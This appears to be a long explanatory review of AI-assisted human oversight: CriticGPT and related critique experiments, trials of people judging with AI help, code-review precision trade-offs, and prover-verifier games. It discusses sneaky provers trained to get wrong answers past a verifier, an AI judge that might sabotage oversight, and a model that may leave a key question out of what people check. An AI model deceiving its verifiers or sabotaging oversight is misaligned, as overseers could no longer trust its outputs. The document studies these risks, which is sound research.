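The paper's error bars show one standard error, so a difference can look convincing when it is mostly noise. If the two groups are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the planted flaw, that is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least twice its standard error before anyone relies on it.

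| Measure | Without help | With help | Difference | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% | 18 points | 2.5 |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Valid and novel critiques per answer | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

The differences in planted flaws and in valid critiques are clearly statistically significant. The difference in novel critiques is not, although Saunders and colleagues list it among their findings. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than four times in ten. Both groups reviewed the same summaries, so a test that used the pairing would give slightly different results, but it would be unlikely to make so small a difference significant.

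The share of planted flaws that raters found rose from 27% to 45% with critiques, an increase of two-thirds, though Saunders and colleagues summarise it as 50%. The ratio of the two rates is uncertain, with values from about 1.3 to 2.1 lying within one standard error. Even with eight critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The share of critiques that were valid barely changed, at 71% with help and 73% without, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the ones people wrote alone. But because people wrote more critiques with help, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer.

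As with tampering in code, though, flaws that people plant may differ from a model's own mistakes.

### The comparison test that OpenAI dropped

Saunders and colleagues began with choosing between answers, the task that raters mostly do in RLHF. They wanted to show that a single rater chose more accurately with critiques, and they treated the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the correct choice.

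Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. Raters compared answers faster with help, but the experiment needed much more labour to show any effect, and the researchers abandoned it. They turned to critique-writing partly because they expected the benefit of help to be easiest to measure on that task.

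The researchers' standard may have hidden some of the benefit, because it counts an assisted rater as wrong when they catch a flaw that all five unassisted raters missed. Critics are supposed to fix such shared blind spots. Still, the published gain is in the number of flaws people report, and the researchers could not show a gain in the choices used to train the model.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop both RLHF and the debate proposal and had worked with the OpenAI team, reviewed the results soon after they came out. He thought this was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting. He would have preferred to see how much critiques improved the speed and accuracy of people's verdicts, as judged by others who had read the text carefully, but he noted that the effects were small and that a clear answer would have taken a huge amount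 of human time. He considered the planted flaws the cleanest measurement in the paper, though the control for time did not fully satisfy him. He called the work "a promising sign of life" but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach would work for alignment in practice.

### Programmers with CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test on harder material. Their reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time, usually because it was broken or not in English.

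In the assisted condition, reviewers started with a draft containing CriticGPT's comments. They often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

Other raters from the same pool then compared four critiques of the same code side by side. They did not know which critiques came from a person, a model or both, and nobody rated their own work. They saw a description of the known bug and scored each critique on the questions used in training.

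The code contained either inserted bugs, which were added deliberately, or detected bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had caught. Inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find. Detected bugs are more natural, but they exclude any bug the first rater missed, and people most need help finding those.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than unassisted reviewers did, and on these bugs raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. After reading the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues concluded that the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Reviewers also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers thought it "surely possible" to find people who could beat the models, so the comparison is with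 OpenAI's usual reviewers, not the best available ones.

The advantage was smaller on detected bugs:

| Comparison on detected bugs | Preference | 69% interval | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone over a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 91 |
| Person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 73 |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 90 |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error on either side of the estimate and is much narrower than the 95% interval most papers report. All three preferences are still at least four standard errors above 50%, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

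Elo scores come from chess, where they predict the result of a game from the two players' ratings. McAleese and colleagues estimate the probability that a rater prefers a critique from source A to one from source B as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. This has the same form as the reward model's formula for preferences, on a different scale. Turning it around gives the difference in score that corresponds to any preference rate:

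R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)).

A 60% preference corresponds to 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. An 80% preference corresponds to about 241 points, and a 50% preference to zero. On this scale, the models' lead over people on inserted bugs was more than two and a half times CriticGPT's lead on detected bugs. Much of CriticGPT's training used inserted bugs, so the smaller lead is a better guide to ordinary use.

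### What "60% of the time" means

OpenAI began its announcement by saying that people who use CriticGPT to review ChatGPT's code "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Some press reports wrongly described this as a 60% improvement in performance. The figure comes from the experiment in the second row of the table above. A second rater compared an assisted and an unassisted critique of the same code, and preferred the assisted one in about 60% of pairs. If CriticGPT had made no difference, the figure would have been 50%.

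A preference rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning critique was. Suppose CriticGPT made no difference in 80 pairs out of 100 and clearly improved the critique in the other 20. Raters would prefer the assisted critique in about half of the 80 pairs and all of the 20, which again makes 60. They would also prefer it in 60 pairs if help made every critique very slightly better. These two cases have quite different consequences for training, because catching a few more serious bugs matters more than slightly improving the wording of every critique.

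Comprehensiveness is closer to what the training needs, because a critique is marked down only if it omits a clear and severe problem. McAleese and colleagues report that a critic's help made people's critiques substantially more comprehensive on detected bugs. This is stronger evidence of better checking than raters' overall preference, for which they also considered accuracy, conciseness and style. But comprehensiveness is a matter of opinion, and raters agreed about it less than about whether a critique caught the known bug.

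Another headline figure, 63%, has two meanings. McAleese and colleagues write in their abstract that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI's announcement gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. Both are correct, because the rates were 62.8% and 62.7%, which round to the same number.

McAleese and colleagues also tried to measure raters' accuracy against known right answers. For difficult competition-style programming problems, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Raters saw one critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running any code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy.

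The researchers suspected that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems correctly, while the critic had only one attempt to find what was wrong with the incorrect solutions. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure that later made critiques more complete, so a stronger critic might do better. But in both 2022 and 2024, when OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques led people to choose the better answer, any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

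### The "flawless" answers

The researchers next had CriticGPT comment on each answer in a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

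The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the critic did not necessarily make people four times as likely to find a problem. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, those with confirmed problems would make up 24% of 25%, or 6% of the total, which is no more than second raters found alone. If it flagged half, they would make up 12%.

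The reviewers' situations also differed. Someone who has just read a description of a problem is more likely to mark an answer down than someone who hasn't, whether or not the problem is real. A fair test would have two groups of reviewers rate the same flagged answers, one with the critiques and one without, and compare the ratings.

McAleese and colleagues report that the critic found hundreds of errors in data that had been rated flawless, even though it was trained to review code. A company could therefore use it to help decide which old ratings to check again. Ranking the answers by the reward model's scores for their critiques raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the number of invented ones.

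### Later trials of assisted judgement

Researchers outside OpenAI have since tested AI help on people in several fields, with mixed results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers to review small Python and Java programs containing 48 deliberately inserted quality issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. They asked each developer to review three programs: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a complete review that listed every inserted issue. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but presented them as the work of an AI.

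Developers found a median of 50% of the inserted issues whether they worked alone or with GPT-4's review. GPT-4 had already listed 42% of the issues on average, so the developers who started from its review added very little. They reported more issues in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Starting from a review also narrowed developers' attention, as they commented on 371 different lines of code between them, compared with 484 for those who worked alone. Developers who used the reviews saved no time, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code.

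This does not directly contradict the CriticGPT result. Tufano and colleagues used a general-purpose model with a one-sentence instruction, while OpenAI used a trained critic. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The estimated benefit is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving a developer's odds of finding an issue to doubling them. The narrowing of attention is more worrying, because it would lead reviewers to miss the issues that the critic misses. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they submit their own.

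Developers who received the complete review usually reported all of the inserted issues, so a good enough critic would solve much of the problem. Some critics now come closer to providing a complete review. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 of them, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. A critic can catch an omission from a summary by comparing it with the original passage, but it has no original to compare a paper with. Litvak did not count false alarms or test whether the output helped human reviewers.

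The benefits of AI code review are also uneven in ordinary use. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers acted on many of the AI's comments but reported that others were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

Some of the variation comes from which parts of the AI's output people see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups and focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

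People without help were right about 69.3% of these sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. When the fact-checker also showed its reasoning and verdict, people did better if the verdict was right but worse if it was wrong. The overall gain was not significant. A critique is more like the reasoning and verdict than the evidence, because it argues that something is wrong. This suggests critics would help more if they pointed raters to material the raters could check themselves.

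Even the help from evidence did not last when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters. By then, practice had raised the raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer gave them a significant benefit, and seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A gain in a single experiment may therefore shrink or reverse once raters know the task better.

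An assisted rater should also do better than someone who accepts every answer the AI gives. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people and difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% before they consulted it to 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

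Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, while the others scored 69%, and they did better on the questions that the model got wrong, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. In a second study, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and some also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

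A critic is a single adviser that always argues against the answer, and other experiments suggest that people judge better when they hear both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI. When the single adviser contradicted their initial belief, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and among those who had started with the scientific consensus it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human judges who heard a single adviser, heard a debate, or deliberated in a group, and also found that debate helped people correct themselves. In fact-checking, however, Jain and colleagues found that a one-round debate left raters about as accurate as before.

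*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) also tested the proposal to criticise the critiques in a small human trial. People who assessed an AI model's answers to maths questions from China's university entrance exam were right 53% of the time, while the model's answers were right 46% of the time. When people assessed the model's critiques of answers, they were right 56% of the time, while the critiques were right about 48% of the time. The increase in people's accuracy is modest, and they had more material at the later stage, so it is weak evidence that each additional layer makes judgement easier.

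The clearest recent benefit comes from a task where checking a claim is much faster than finding it. In the United States, a court can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. In debt cases, staff must first confirm that the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this review, where case files average about 55 pages. It gives a verdict on each requirement and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original document.

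The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly gave some the assistant, and asked everyone to review 12 cases. Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The gains were largest on requirements that involve searching many pages. For example, assisted students made 62% fewer errors when they checked the debt balance. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations that an unassisted student would have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

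Much of the improvement came from students no longer rejecting paperwork that was in order. There were too few real defects to measure reliably how many more of them the students caught. Assisted students were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant.

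## False alarms, and what people add to a critic

The law students caught most of their assistant's mistakes. Programmers who used CriticGPT also had to catch its mistakes, because it made many. McAleese and colleagues reported that their methods had lowered the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, but that it was "still quite high".

One program in their paper encrypts and decrypts messages with pycryptodome, a Python library. CriticGPT objected that the code imports the library as `Crypto` instead of its "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`, which risks a clash with an outdated and insecure library. It also objected that the code discards the authentication tag, a short piece of data that reveals whether anyone has altered the message. The researchers note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. The objection about the tag is sound. The objection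 about the name is partly right, since the two libraries can clash, but pycryptodome installs as `Crypto` by default. A rater who doesn't know the library would have to look that up, and the wording gives no sign that this comment is the doubtful one.

### Why a critic that says more is wrong more often

Two standard measures of a critic are precision, the share of its claims that are true, and recall, the share of the real bugs that it reports. Suppose a program has five bugs. A critic that makes four comments, three of them right, has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. If it makes ten comments in total and finds one more bug, its recall rises to 80% but its precision falls to 40%.

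Let pₖ be the chance that a critic's k-th comment identifies a new, real bug. For K comments on a program with B bugs,

expected recall = (p₁ + … + p_K) / B

expected precision = (p₁ + … + p_K) / K.

An extra comment can raise recall and cannot lower it. It lowers precision if it is less likely to be right than the average earlier comment, as is usual when the critic starts with the problems it rates as most certain.

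Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, both those people had inserted and those people had already found.

Their measurements differ slightly from precision and recall because raters judged whole critiques. For example, they judged whether a critique contained at least one hallucinated bug, not how many. This scoring penalises longer critiques. If every comment has a 10% chance of being false, a critique with two comments contains at least one false comment 19% of the time, and a critique with five does so 41% of the time. Some of the trade-off would therefore appear even if a critic's later comments were as reliable as its earlier ones.

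CriticGPT's search procedure has four settings that control how many problems it reports. Raters compared critiques from all four on code with detected bugs. The longer critiques were more comprehensive but more likely to contain a hallucinated bug or a nitpick. The settings form a Pareto curve, so moving from one to another improves one measure only by worsening the other.

Training still shifted that curve. When the researchers ran the same search with ordinary ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive, but no setting made them as precise as CriticGPT's could be. Without the search, CriticGPT was precise but could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The researchers attributed this to the caution it had learned and to the smaller amount of computing power they had used to train it.

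McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for RLHF, because finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a model separately for each one, which was too expensive. Missed bugs go unpenalised, but if a rater believes a false alarm, the reward model learns to penalise good code. They warned that critics could remove some human biases and introduce new ones, which might make the trained model worse if they were consistent.

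A developer can also ease the trade-off by running several reviews and pooling them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test on 1,000 pull requests in which pooling raised the F1 score by up to 43.67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. The paper reports a false-positive rate with each of its own recall figures. Litvak's counts of the errors that AI reviewers caught in psychology papers would be easier to interpret if they also came with a false-positive rate.

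### A person as a filter

OpenAI compared critiques from four sources: people alone, people who started from CriticGPT's comments, CriticGPT alone and ChatGPT alone.

| Source of the critique | Comprehensiveness | Hallucinated bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Well below the team | Fewest |
| Person with CriticGPT | About level with CriticGPT | Between the person and CriticGPT |
| CriticGPT alone | Above ChatGPT | More than the team |
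| ChatGPT alone | Below CriticGPT | Most |

OpenAI announced that teams of people and the critic model wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and hallucinated fewer bugs than the model alone. Both statements are true, but each compares the team with whichever partner was weaker on that measure. People added little or nothing to the critic's coverage, and using the critic made people's comments less accurate.

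The paper's introduction says the team wrote "more comprehensive critiques" than the models could, but a later caption says that teams do not increase comprehensiveness. Both can be right if the introduction is comparing the team with critics that make false claims at the same rate. At any setting that produced as few false claims as the team did, CriticGPT alone would have missed more bugs. Raters' overall preferences do not show this advantage. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a person's slightly more often than they preferred the team's critiques to a person's.

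Reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so the team's advantage in accuracy probably came from the deletions. The team's critiques remained about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, so the reviewers must have kept most of the comments that mattered or made up for any they deleted.

Having a person filter a critic's comments becomes less useful as the critic makes fewer false ones. A reviewer might delete half of a critic's false comments and, by mistake, a tenth of its true ones. If 70 of every 100 comments are true, the reviewer removes 15 false comments and 7 true ones. If the critic improves until 95 of every 100 are true, a reviewer deleting at the same rates removes 2 or 3 false comments and 9 or 10 true ones. Filtering would then do more harm than good, unless false comments are much more harmful than missed bugs. In practice, the reviewer would probably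 also get worse at telling true comments from false ones, because the false comments that a better critic still makes are likely to be more convincing.

Software can also do some of the filtering. In *HalluJudge* (2026), a language model checks whether comments from an AI code reviewer fit the code they are about. In one case, it identified a comment that wrongly treated the value of an authorisation header as optional. Averaged over four ways of asking the question, its precision with Gemini 3 was 0.83 and its recall 0.80. At those rates, it would catch 80 of every 100 hallucinated comments and wrongly flag about 16 sound ones. It checks a comment against its context, so it might miss a false claim about something outside the code, such as the usual name of a library.

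### Advice that is convincingly wrong

People can work as filters only if they can tell good advice from bad. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people and 200 claims based on Wikipedia, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to fool readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, either without help or with one of four kinds of help. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the explanations after reading ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

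People without help were right about 59% of the claims. The passages raised this to 73% and the explanations to 74%, and people needed only 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation, compared with 2.5 with the passages. On these figures, the explanations look like the better tool. The picture changes when the claims are divided by whether the explanation reached the right verdict:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
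|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One argument for each side | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people were less accurate than a coin toss. They spent about as long on those claims as on the others, so they do not seem to have noticed the problem. Also giving them the passages did not reliably prevent this, even though they read them and took 2.7 minutes per claim. Showing arguments for both sides removed most of the harm from wrong explanations but also much of the benefit from correct ones, because the model could write a plausible case for a false claim. When asked to support the claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, it wrote that he does, although he ranks fifth.

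Each group had only 16 people, so differences of a few points mean little. But the drop from 49% to 35% is large enough to take seriously, and it matches Recchia and colleagues' later finding that people with the explanations scored below the AI's own verdicts. When Si and colleagues asked participants how they had reached their answers, those who had resisted a wrong explanation most often said that it contradicted itself (about 41% of cases). Newer models contradict themselves less often, so people have probably lost much of that warning sign.

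The much stronger fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested misled people in the same way. On the sentences where its confidence was lowest, showing people its reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to about 85% when it was right, but lowered their accuracy when it was wrong. Showing search results and quoted evidence was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right (to 79.3%) without lowering it when the fact-checker was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided).

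In RLHF, the cases where the critic is wrong matter out of proportion to their number. If the critic and the model under training come from the same network, they may make the same mistakes, and raters who defer to the critic will repeatedly approve them. This can happen even when accuracy improves on average.

### What the wider research finds

These results fit the broader pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 measurements from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. Jain and colleagues conclude from the same review that people find it harder to add anything when the AI is already the better judge, as it is for raters with a strong critic. Most of the experiments predate today's assistants, but the gap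 between people and AI has since widened on many tasks, which makes it harder still for people to contribute.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the same experiments and reports that most never told participants whether their answers were right. In the experiments that did, AI explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone. In experiments without this feedback, explanations were associated with worse results. The experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that feedback caused the difference.

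If feedback does help raters, it is hard to give, because raters are used when nobody has a key to check the answers against. A company could partly solve this by mixing code with inserted bugs, and critiques that report invented bugs, into the raters' normal work and telling them afterwards what they had missed or wrongly accepted. This would teach them to spot the kinds of error that people know how to plant.

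### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

People can also contribute without seeing the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement between runs as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when the confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several people.

The fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with about 80.6% for the people's majority vote. On the 280 least certain sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Those sentences made up about 15% of the total, so handing them to people raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and evidence, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that last gain may come from practice, because many of these raters had done the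 task before, and in a later round combined accuracy reached 90.3% without assistance.

This is one of the clearer cases in which people and AI together did better than either alone. The gain depended on the AI being less confident when it was likely to be wrong, and on people being more accurate than the AI in those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same conditions across nine datasets on expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions.

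The researchers set aside one dataset that the model had almost mastered. On the remaining questions, the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. Even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78%, because the model was wrong and the people right on just 8.9% of the questions.

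The researchers then gave people help on the questions where the model was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The improvement came mostly from questions the model had got right, where people gained 17.4 points. Their 5.3-point gain on questions it had got wrong was not statistically significant. People also tended to choose the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

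Results were mixed on detecting deception, the task closest to what OpenAI wanted human oversight for. In one set of conversations, people scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%, a difference of one answer in 60. They succeeded on different cases, with people detecting social manipulation and the model detecting technical threats. A good rule for dividing the cases between them could have used this difference, but the model's confidence could not guide that choice because it predicted the model's errors no better than chance.

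Xu and colleagues also had the model break each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to people. This improved people's results on some other tasks, including ones with long documents, by 10 to 25 points, but it didn't help them detect deception. The model's smaller questions covered the apparent subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An AI that chooses which questions people see may therefore leave out the most important one.

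The participants were not experts, and specialists might have added much more on the hardest scientific questions. But GPT-5-mini, a small model, beat ordinary raters by 19 points on average, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable.

Jain and colleagues expect people to still have a role when AI becomes the better judge. They argue that people and AI have different weaknesses, so it would be harder for a model in training to exploit both, and that people remain the authority on what people want. They also point out that an AI judge might deliberately sabotage the process. A person can guard against sabotage only if they can notice it without the AI's help.

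### OpenAI's code reviewer

In the Codex reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall, so that programmers would keep reading its comments. They wanted each comment to be worth more than the trouble it caused, and expressed this as

value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where the C terms are the cost that a correct warning saves, the cost of having a person check the warning, and the further damage that a false alarm does.

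Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is

60p − 10 − 15(1 − p) = 75p − 25.

This is positive only if p is above one third. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves the programmer 12.5 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses them 10. For a bug that would take 600 minutes to fix later, the threshold drops to about 4%. So a reviewer should report a possible security hole on slight evidence, but mention a clumsy variable name only if someone will almost certainly care.

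The formula assumes that the person who checks a comment reaches the right answer, but Si and colleagues' participants often did not. A programmer who believes a false alarm may change code that was working, which could waste far more than 15 minutes.

CriticGPT read only a question and a single block of code. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving a critic more information improved both precision and recall. When GPT-5 saw only the lines a programmer had changed, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and the ability to run the code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved the results further. Many apparent bugs turn out not to be bugs once a reviewer sees how the rest of the program uses the code, and running a program can answer questions that reading it can't. Developers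 can still adjust the balance between precision and recall with written instructions, which can range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting everything.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, 52.7% of its comments led the programmer to change the code. That rate is at best a rough guide to precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment about something minor or accept a false one. Programmers also often had Codex make the change. In those cases the same model may have written the code, criticised it and revised it, with a person approving each step.

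Trębacz and colleagues also varied how many tokens a new reviewer could use to look for problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. This supports the idea that checking work takes less computation than producing it. But when the reviewer had fewer tokens, its recall fell faster on code that Codex had written than on code by people. Codex's mistakes may be subtler, or the model may have particular trouble seeing its own. The results don't show which explanation is right, and the test contained only problems that people had been able to confirm.

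Trębacz and colleagues at the company call it "a serious risk" that teams will treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. A preference for precision adds to this risk, because people come to trust a reviewer that rarely raises false alarms and then read too much into its silence. Trębacz and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that fewer changes have needed a later bug fix since the reviewer came into use, which suggests that programmers have not become careless enough to cancel out the benefit.

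In 2024, McAleese and colleagues warned that strong bug detection could also help attackers who have a program's source code, but they did not believe CriticGPT was good enough to change the cybersecurity landscape.

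## How a model is trained to write solutions that a weaker model can check

In legibility training, a strong model learns to write solutions that a much weaker one accepts as correct. It can do this by explaining its work clearly, but also by exploiting the weaker model's mistakes. Much of the method is meant to make the second approach harder.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

The idea comes from interactive proofs, a topic in complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a game between two neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is rewarded for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not that is correct. The prover therefore helps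 the verifier when the right answer is yes and works against it when the right answer is no.

One test used small grids of red and blue squares, with a plus sign in each grid. The verifier had to say whether the plus was blue, but it could look at only part of the grid and relied on the prover to tell it where. If the plus was blue, the prover learned to send its location. If not, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier learned to look there and answer no.

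For comparison, the researchers trained another verifier with a prover whose objective was always the right answer. They then froze both verifiers and trained new provers to fool them. The verifier from the game rejected nearly every false claim, while the one trained only with the cooperative prover accepted them all.

The result of the game depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues found that a prover that commits first does best by sending messages that carry no information, which leaves the verifier to guess. If both players commit at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover. If the verifier already knows the question when it picks a strategy, it can pick "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that question, and never learn to check anything. The game works reliably when the verifier commits first, before it sees the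 questions. Other games need a different order, such as the form of debate that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses, where the prover commits first because a prover that always answers correctly wins against any opponent.

### Completeness, soundness and the theorem

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to maths problems for OpenAI's third demonstration. Let x be a problem and z a written solution. Write correct(x, z) = 1 if the solution's final answer matches the known answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier gives each solution a score v(x, z) from 0 to 1. A helpful prover h and a verifier v form a perfect pair if they have two properties:

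- **Completeness:** for every problem x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1. The prover always solves the problem, and the verifier always accepts the solution.
- **Soundness:** for every prover s and every problem x, if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0. No prover can get a wrong solution accepted.

A verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything, but neither approach makes it both. "Every prover" here means every prover of the same type as the helpful one, because in practice people need to decide whether to trust a model of a given size and design.

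In the game, the prover plays two roles. A helpful prover should write correct solutions and a sneaky prover wrong ones, and both should convince the verifier. Let q = 1 if a solution fits the role and q = 0 if it doesn't. The prover's reward r(v, q) has to satisfy two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing one gets a higher reward. The verifier scores an even mix of helpful and sneaky solutions and is penalized whenever its score differs from the truth.

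According to Theorem 1 of the paper, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they are part of a "verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium" of this game. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy. "Verifier-leading" means that the verifier first fixes how it will score every possible solution, and the prover then writes whatever earns the most under that scoring. The verifier has to plan for this, like an examiner who publishes a marking scheme knowing that students will look for loopholes.

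The proof covers both directions. Suppose first that the pair is complete and sound. The helpful prover already receives the maximum reward, r(1, 1). Every wrong solution scores 0, so the sneaky prover receives r(0, 1) whatever error it makes, and it would receive less for a correct solution. The verifier incurs no penalty. No player can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose the players are at an equilibrium, so the verifier incurs no penalty. If the helpful prover got some problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by solving it. If the verifier marked down one of the helpful prover's correct solutions, it would incur a penalty. And if some wrong solution had a score above 0, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by writing it. Each case contradicts the assumption, so the pair must be complete and sound.

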